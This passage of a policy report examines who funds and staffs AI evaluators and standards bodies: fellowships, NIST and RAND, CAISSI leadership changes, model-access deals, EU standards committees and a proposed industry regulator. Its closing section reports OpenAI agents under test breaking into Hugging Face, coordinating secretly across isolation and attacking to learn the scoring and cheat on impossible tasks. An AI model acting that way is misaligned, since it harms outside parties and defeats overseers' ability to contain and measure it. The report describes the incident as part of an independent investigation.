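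A similar dispute began in October 2023 over fellows in Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit then about a year old, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon tied the fellows to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term dangers.

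Critics thought this would also help large AI companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji told Politico that Open Philanthropy favoured licences for advanced AI, which only a few rich companies could readily obtain. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to a summary of the story in The New American, a conservative magazine. The two had separated only recently. Levine acknowledged that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, and the foundation provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A funder that helped to design a programme may be able to influence it without vetting each fellow.

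Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, called the influence covert. Horizon now lists past fellows and their placements on its website, so that description no longer fits well and may never have. The programme also continued after the dispute. Horizon advertises salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and has placed fellows at the White House and the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent. Nothing suggests that any of them tested models, but at these salaries a foundation could staff an evaluator cheaply. Ten fellows at about $134,000 each, the middle of that range, would cost $1.3 million a year. CAISSI's $10 million could pay for about forty people, and the fellows would add a quarter to that number.

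Staff from outside organisations can draw political objections even when the government covers their salaries. Benjamin Buchanan joined the Biden White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and worked on AI policy there. Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). CSET had received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that such staff could be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that President Trump has also hired AI experts under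 the law that allows such arrangements. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. If so, Open Philanthropy would have influenced policy by making certain experts easier to find, without needing to give Buchanan instructions.

### The dispute over NIST and RAND

The dispute closest to AI evaluation concerned the new US AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023 six leading members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about its plans for research grants. NIST staff had told the committee's staff on 2 November that the agency meant to fund two outside groups, without apparent competition. After that, NIST didn't mention the plan at a public session on the institute or at a later briefing for congressional staff.

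The letter didn't name the groups, but two anonymous sources told Politico that one was the research organisation RAND, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and its senior staff had contributed heavily to the executive order that led NIST to set up the institute. The lawmakers' footnotes cited a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. One of the sources complained that people worried about extinction from AI had no benchmarks, but this source worked on policy at a large technology company, which may have had its own reasons to want a different adviser.

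NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process, had made no decisions and kept its scientific independence. It wouldn't say whether RAND was one of the groups, and RAND didn't answer questions about a partnership.

Under this plan, NIST would have paid RAND with public money, so Open Philanthropy wouldn't have been funding NIST. The worry was that NIST, short of its own experts, would buy expertise that a foundation had already paid to develop and would adopt the foundation's priorities too, a kind of donor agenda-setting. A competition would have made the choice fairer, but it might not have changed the agenda if most groups with the right skills had the same funder.

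Lawmakers Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren were among the signatories listed in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Ten weeks later, all three asked for an extra $10 million in public money to establish the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). An institute with its own specialists would rely less on those from RAND.

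### Hiring from developers, and the removal of Collin Burns

Evaluators also get expertise by hiring people trained by AI developers. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the US centre, then called CAISI. He held the post for four days, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

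Accounts of Burns's removal differ. The Commerce Department told the Daily Signal that it had decided to go in a different direction, and sources said that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, a government technology site, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

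There was a reasonable case against the appointment. Burns had joined Anthropic in December 2024 and would have gone almost directly from there to overseeing tests of its models and its competitors'. He might have been too lenient towards former colleagues, or too hard on them in trying to seem fair. Rival developers might have hesitated to show him unreleased products.

But an agency can manage that conflict by making a new director sell any shares, stay out of decisions about a former employer for a year or two, and leave those tests to a deputy. These rules would apply to someone from any company. The reported objection was to one company that the president's officials were fighting, and none of the accounts suggests that Burns's time at OpenAI was a problem. The administration evidently didn't object to hiring from developers in general, since three months later Kratsios, the president's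 science adviser, proposed his "tours of duty" for industry experts.

The removal therefore protected the centre from one possible conflict and probably made it more dependent on the White House. Staff had seen that someone could lose their job over a connection with an unpopular company. If the centre later found Anthropic's safeguards better than a rival's, its testers might worry about how the White House would react. The centre also lost a director who knew first-hand how developers train and test models.

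Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no such tie. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months, and the department said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started only at the end of June, then took over as acting head. This much turnover might have been harder for the centre's leaders to cope with than a conflict of interest.

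### What the access agreements cover

Developers' most valuable contribution is early access to their models. Neither British nor American law requires them to provide it.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers taking part | Leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024; Google, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026 |
| What they provide | Models before release, and some knowledge of how they build them | Closed models, which the government asks for 30 days before release |
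| Who can stop access | The developer, or a government that can put pressure on it | The developer |
| Who learns the results | The developer, in time to change the model, and the British government | The government and the developer |

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Later in May, the Commerce Department deleted the webpage about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. An executive order in June asked companies to submit models 30 days before release, and in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing them. The framework covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

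*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House decided not to publish the framework and showed it only to a select group of companies. Secrecy makes sense for test questions, since a developer could train a model to answer them, but much less sense for the rules on who may see a draft, ask for changes or delay a report. The companies under review may know those rules while the public doesn't. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that other firms wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

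A developer may also be the one to describe the test results to the public. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on new Anthropic models because of their hacking ability, and lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic then said that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted by Mitchell in *SCOOP*). Anthropic's account may be accurate, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so the public heard the government researchers' favourable verdict from the company they had tested.

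Developers gain from these arrangements, which limits their power over the evaluators. They get free testing by specialists, and a good result can help them with customers or, as in June, with officials. An American developer that refused to cooperate might also provoke the US government into blocking its model. The British government has less leverage over developers. If UK AISI worked with five developers equally and one left after a harsh report, the institute would lose a fifth of its pre-release testing, and more money from the Treasury couldn't replace it.

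### The American request to test first

In September 2026 UK AISI lost access for a reason unrelated to its reports. On 24 September Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Their sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

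The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The policy makes some sense because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed theirs, and each extra organisation with a copy could leak it. But the British institute had been testing such models before release for years.

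Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain American organisations could use it and that the company was working with the government to widen access. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request covered these models too, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). UK AISI could presumably still test the released versions as an ordinary customer, but that would be too late to get faults fixed before launch, and the institute wouldn't have the versions without safeguards.

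The companies were formally free to refuse. But the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and in July it began requiring its approval for the lists of organisations that got early access to the most powerful models, according to CNBC reporting cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An official told CNBC that participation was "voluntary", but a company that had just spent weeks negotiating the return of its own products would probably have doubted that. A developer that wanted to skip a British test could also have used the request as an excuse without outsiders being able to tell.

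The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers may again give UK AISI their models early, but nothing requires them to.

This was political interference by a foreign government, and there is no sign that a developer arranged it. It worked because the developers controlled UK AISI's access and had more to fear from the US government than from the British one. Bloomberg has called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but its budget made no difference. The EU's legal power to demand access to a model would have given the companies a reason to resist the request, though they might have responded by delaying their European releases.

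### Computing power and model credits

The institutes depend less on companies for computing power. The AI Security Institute can use the AI Research Resource, Britain's public network of AI supercomputers. Its American counterpart has received money from the federal technology fund (Nihill and Alder, 2024, *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*). Amazon's cloud credits for the Alignment Project go to outside grant-holders, so they don't pay for the AI Security Institute's tests.

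Public computers can run open-weight models and the simulated networks that agents try to attack, but testing a closed model normally uses computing time on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can charge its usual price, give a discount or supply free credits. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published which arrangement it has, or on what terms.

The terms matter because an evaluator that saves money by running fewer attempts can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. An evaluator that tries ten times has a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while one that tries 50 times has a 92% chance. If the full test has 200 tasks and each attempt costs $50, testing a model costs $100,000 with ten attempts per task and $500,000 with 50. Running the 50-attempt version on 20 models would use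 up CAISSI's entire $10 million.

Free credits would make the long test affordable, but unlike with most gifts, the worry is that the developer will give too little. More credits allow a more thorough search for faults, so a developer that gives few could look safer than it is. An evaluator can guard against this by publishing the number of attempts beside each score and paying for more when a developer's allowance runs out.

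A developer that hosts the model may also be able to read what the evaluator sends to it. This can help its engineers repair faults quickly, but it can also show them the test questions. They could then train the next model on those questions, either deliberately or by accidentally leaving the records in the training data. Unless the developer agreed not to keep the records, or to let the model run on government machines, the evaluator would need to write new tasks for each release, which would require more of the specialists it is already short of.

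## Standards bodies staffed and financed by industry

Even an evaluator with its own engineers, computers and copies of every model must decide what to measure and what counts as a pass. It can design its own tests, as UK AISI does, or use a technical standard, a published document that sets requirements for a product or process and often includes methods for checking whether they are met.

The measure a standard uses can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a hiring system recommends 60% of male applicants and 48% of female applicants for interview. A standard that requires the women's rate to be at least four-fifths of the men's would pass the system, because 48 is exactly 80% of 60. A standard that allows a gap of no more than ten percentage points would fail it. Two honest evaluators with the same data would therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on which measure a committee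 had chosen years earlier.

That committee usually belongs to a private nonprofit funded by membership fees and sales of its standards. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it in response to comments until the group reaches a rough consensus. The draft then goes out for public comment and to a vote. Employers, rather than the standards body, normally pay the experts and usually cover their travel, so a company that lends an engineer for two years makes a large contribution that never appears in the body's accounts.

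Influence through participation means shaping a body's decisions by supplying the people who draft, comment and vote. Unlike a donation, it involves no payment that the body can refuse, cap or publish. A donor can also withdraw funding after an unwelcome decision, but a company's threat to stop participating would be weak, since leaving would give its rivals more control over the draft. The fear of losing a funder therefore matters less here than who can afford to keep participating.

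### The European committee on AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts, but leaves much of the detail to standards. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee called JTC 21 in 2021, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked them to write these standards.

These are harmonised standards, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as part of EU law. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but few will want to. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess themselves, so the committee is in effect writing the test that companies will apply to their own products.

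JTC 21's standards don't cover general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which fall under a separate code of practice. Developers discussed drafts of the code with the chairs in workshops that other groups couldn't attend, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. *Bias baked in* mainly examines JTC 21's membership, which CEN and CENELEC don't publish. The group identified 143 people who appeared to be involved.

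| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of those firms had one representative each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

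The researchers found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name. They added others from colleagues' posts and from conference profiles in which people described their own role. They couldn't confirm every name, and their list covered only part of the membership. The Commission told them there were more than 200 registered experts, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the number above 300. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who declares their membership online. That seems too confident, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a good commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee that a civil servant doesn't have.

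JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness surveyed members in March 2025 and got a different result. The European Commission later told the EU's Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey, the Commission had accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority. The membership may have changed, but the survey's categories could also explain much of the difference. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count had called themselves independents, 62% of that sample would have come from outside industry. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how consultants were classified.

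The classification matters because consultants don't have to say who is paying them. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources thought that large companies hired consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies had no office. One anonymous expert described watching people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, then learning that "they all have the same line manager".

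The evidence is stronger for the national standards bodies, which vote on JTC 21's drafts. A few of them publish the membership of their AI committees, so there is no need to rely on LinkedIn. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has a branch, and Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position its national committee agreed on, but can choose how hard to argue for it.

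Head counts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the drafts and at most five wrote them. Having so few writers could favour a company that pays someone to draft full time, or just as easily one determined academic.

#### What the standards bodies and the Commission answered

CEN and CENELEC didn't answer the campaigners' request for a list of members. In a later statement to the Ombudsman, they defended the process more than the membership. They pointed out that every draft goes through a public enquiry, and said they had done much more than usual to inform outsiders, with a website, an online discussion group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, explains that anyone in a member country can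 comment in the enquiry without joining a national body. By the time the enquiry opens, though, the working group has already chosen the standard's structure and most of its measures.

The Commission called industry's majority "functional", because standards are highly technical and companies are their main users. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts, but a requirement to disclose them would exclude nobody. The Commission also said that the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. It therefore has no official figures on the balance of interests that it asks CEN and CENELEC to maintain.

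The EU pays for some opposition by funding four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in all kinds of standard-setting. Their average annual grants are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union group ETUC. If an experienced specialist costs €120,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for three people to cover every subject from machinery to AI. None of the four has a vote, but they have some influence over the drafts. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups.

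#### A case that industry lost

The best evidence on whether industry participation distorted a standard comes from a dispute over quality management, the procedures a company uses to ensure its products comply with the rules. A Microsoft employee had edited the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt the international standard.

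The international standard treated risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own lost opportunities and profit, and an evaluator checking its procedures would have had no grounds to object. Members of JTC 21 resisted, the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and the committee wrote a European one instead. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to that standard, EN 18286, in the Official Journal, making it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

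Carpenter and Moss would accept that companies worked for a particular result here, but they wouldn't call the outcome capture, because the companies didn't get it. The review by a public body seems to have mattered a great deal. But the argument held up work on the subject for more than a year, and some participants suspected that delay suited the companies. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the main high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Companies benefit from the postponement whether or not anyone planned it. Small firms probably gain least from waiting for standards, since they are less able to prepare for several possible versions.

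The campaigners also complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy. In November 2026 she found no maladministration by the Commission, concluding that it holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews their work properly (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The remaining AI standards will therefore probably come from a committee whose members the public can't identify.

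### NIST's AI consortium

The American government has tried a looser arrangement. In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium that would support its new AI Safety Institute. In a Federal Register notice, it asked applicants what expertise, products, data or models they could contribute, and it required those it chose to sign a cooperative research agreement. By law, both the federal laboratory and its partners in such an agreement can contribute staff time, equipment and the use of buildings, but only the partners can contribute money.

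More than 200 organisations had joined by the launch in February 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as universities and civil society groups. Working groups covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and attacking models to find weaknesses.

Members have less formal power than the national bodies behind JTC 21, because NIST writes and publishes its own guidelines without a members' vote. The guidelines are also voluntary. The risk comes from NIST's shortage of specialists. If a developer offers a ready-made way to measure some danger and NIST has nobody to design a better one, the developer's method may become the official one by default. That method might also be the best available, which is presumably why NIST asked for outside help.

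The clearest attempt to change the consortium's agenda came from the government. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". It isn't clear that the companies asked for this, so it looks more like political interference than capture. Outsiders now can't easily tell how much the consortium still does.

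### A self-regulator for frontier AI

The third arrangement would give industry the most control. In a self-regulatory organisation, an industry funds and runs a body that sets and enforces rules for its members. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one to test the most powerful models before release. He thought it would need substantial funding, which would "likely mostly come from industry", to hire good people and buy enough computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

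Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The fullest retelling of that report is in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It gives the authority four tasks:

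1. support testing by third parties before a model's release
2. write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
3. turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
4. set qualifications for independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself, which would overlap with the work of the US centre, then still called CAISI. Some members doubted that the centre had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the testing. If the authority wrote the standard, certified the auditors and ran the tests, developers would pay for every stage of their own assessment, and the government's tests would be the only outside check.

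The names under discussion suggest that the companies wanted people whom both political parties would trust. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the US centre. If appointed, Christiano would have ties to a funder, the new authority and the public evaluator. The companies hadn't yet contacted some people on the list, so it shows what the founders had in mind more than who will serve.

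#### What the plan leaves out of its model

The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA gets no tax money. It collects fines and charges its member firms fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading volume, so on paper it is an evaluator funded entirely by the firms it evaluates.

FINRA's independence from any one firm comes mostly from the law. A brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes an inspection can't cancel its membership and stay in business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules, can change them, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.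 Without a government agency overseeing it, a private body would have trouble getting such powers.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Terms undecided |
| Money | Compulsory fees on members | Probably mostly from industry |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | No government agency |
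| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeal to the SEC | Not set out |

The companies' plan would therefore rely on industry money, as FINRA does, but without the compulsion that makes FINRA's funding secure. A developer could leave after a harsh report, stop paying and carry on selling its models, though it would have to explain its departure to customers and the press. A levy set by law would remove that threat, but the companies can't impose one on themselves.

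Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that the three companies first sought federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the order, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. This makes it hard to sustain the simplest accusation, that the companies invented a private regulator to escape a public one, though they may still prefer the result.

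#### Speed and expertise against weak rules and closed doors

Supporters can back their argument about speed by pointing to the European Commission, which took 41 months to get from its first request to one usable standard. In that time, developers released several generations of models. Three companies that already test their own products could agree on a common method much sooner. They also know things that a committee of outsiders would have to discover, such as which tests a model can cheat on and how much effort it takes to bring out a hidden ability.

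But part of that speed would come from excluding the people who slow things down. Objectors delayed ISO/IEC 42001 because they had noticed that it measured the wrong kind of risk. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the campaigners that many participants preferred standards based on "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". A body made up only of developers would presumably have more participants with that preference. Its founders could make their existing practices the standard, and an auditor would then truthfully certify that each company met it.

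A strict standard could also serve the companies that write it by keeping out smaller rivals, a form of what Stigler called control over entry. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) warns that the cost of complying with European AI standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian isn't neutral, since he sits on the board of the German AI Association, an industry body, and runs a company that tests AI systems. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on research and development in early 2025, so the audit would have added 0.04% to that, compared with 10% for a rival with a research budget of $50 million.

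Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He competes with them, but he raises a reasonable question about who gets to write the rules. The working group didn't expect to include Meta or most open-model developers in the first round of assessments. These developers could come under the standards later if their models passed an ability threshold that the authority would set.

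Open-weight developers have a particular reason to worry, because a standards body could require companies to be able to withdraw a model after a serious incident. A company can easily do this when the model runs on its own servers, but not when thousands of people have downloaded it. The rule might improve safety, but it would also hurt competitors of the standards body's founders, so its effect on the market wouldn't reveal why the founders had adopted it. It would help to include open-model developers and independent researchers on the committee that writes the rule, and to publish the reasons for the decision.

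Government oversight isn't a complete answer either. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026. A version of FINRA overseen by such an agency would have some protection from the companies but little from the White House, which had already removed one head of the US centre because of his past employer.

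Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the example of accounting. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The committee changed when the SEC refused to recognise its standards. From 2001 its board members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

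The accountants reformed their standards body because they needed something from a regulator. The founders of the AI authority might be in a similar position, since they would want governments to accept its audits. California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. If California or the EU refused to recognise the authority's auditors while the companies still employed its standard-setters, the founders would have a practical reason to end that arrangement.

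## University centres and nonprofit evaluators with private backers

The planned Standards Authority would need qualified auditors, and governments are looking for the same people. Many work at universities and nonprofits, which can often pay more than the civil service and can start on a new problem before a legislature funds it. METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, lists UK AISI among its funders and advises the EU AI Office under a contract that supplies only a small part of METR's income. Donors pay for most of the expertise the EU is using, so they can influence what public evaluators know how to test, much as they can by paying for government staff.

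A company that funds a university centre directly can negotiate terms that outsiders never see. If it contributes to a public grant programme instead, officials can choose the projects without consulting the company. Foundations also fund evaluators, sometimes with money that may come from shares in AI companies.

### Facebook's gift to a university in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to start an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Facebook described the institute as independent. Christoph Lütge, who already held the university's chair in business ethics, became its director.

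According to later German press reports, Facebook would pay in yearly instalments, could stop without giving a reason, and had to agree before the university replaced Lütge. On those terms the institute couldn't count on receiving each year's payment of about $1.5 million, and Facebook was its only announced backer at the start. The clause about the director could matter even if Facebook never used it, since whoever runs an institute largely decides what it studies.

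These terms created a conflict of interest, but they don't show that Facebook changed any research. One could check whether the institute's researchers wrote about Facebook's products less often or less critically than similar ethicists elsewhere. The result would be hard to interpret, because ethicists disagree for many reasons and nobody can repeat their work the way the backcheckers in Gujarat repeated a soot reading.

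### Amazon's share of a public programme

Two months after the Munich announcement, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years. The NSF ran the peer review and chose the grants, and it stated in its call for proposals that Amazon would play no part in the selection. This is a stronger protection than the Alignment Project offered, where each funder could score the shortlisted applications.

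Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, still objected in *Nature* in May 2019. He thought the NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its process for very little money, and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. He put the programme at $7.6 million, or 0.03% of Amazon's research and development spending the year before.

Amazon had a direct interest in fairness research. In January 2019, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that its face-analysis software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong about 31% of the time but made no such errors with lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed their method. The NSF's selection rules did not stop grant-holders from testing the same software. But a programme on "fairness" invites more proposals on making systems accurate across groups than on whether the police should use face recognition. Keeping Amazon out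 of the selection couldn't correct for a research topic that suited the company. A list of funded projects that examined Amazon's products would be better evidence of the programme's independence than the rule excluding Amazon from selection.

Foundations have made similar arrangements. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article on AI safety funding, reports that the NSF ran a $10.9 million AI safety programme in formal partnership with Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Here too, the private partner helped pay for research on a subject it already considered important.

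### What the Grey Hoodie study counted

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked for ties to large technology companies in the CVs and websites of computer science professors who worked on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Slightly more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from such a company.

They also examined professors who had published at least one recent paper on the ethics or social effects of AI. Of the 33 with known funding, 19 (58%) had taken company money. Including past jobs, internships and support during graduate study raised the number to 32 (97%).

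The wider count is less informative than it seems. It gives a summer internship ten years ago the same weight as a large current grant, and almost every computer scientist at universities such as Stanford has probably had some such tie. One ethics paper was enough to qualify, so the 33 included people who mostly did other work. Professors who disclosed their funding may also differ from those who didn't. The study didn't test whether professors with ties reached more favourable conclusions.

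The title refers to the tobacco industry, which responded to evidence about cancer by funding its own research. The Abdallas compared how the two industries improved their public image, found sympathetic academics and influenced the questions that researchers asked. Historians can support the charge against tobacco companies with internal documents that courts forced the companies to release. No similar archive exists for AI companies, so the comparison suggests what to look for but can't show that they had the same intentions.

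A 2023 study of language-technology papers, which Mohamed Abdalla also worked on, found that the presence of industry authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. In *Science* that year, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that US agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The companies' total probably includes much besides research, but academics who need large models clearly have few public sources of funding. Neither study measured whether company money changed the findings.

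### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may work against their users.

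OpenAI paid them nothing but had a large say in what they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had just proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, because many of its tasks were impossible (its creators estimate 30 to 40%), and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. The answer seems accurate and useful, and it also places some of the blame on a test OpenAI didn't design.

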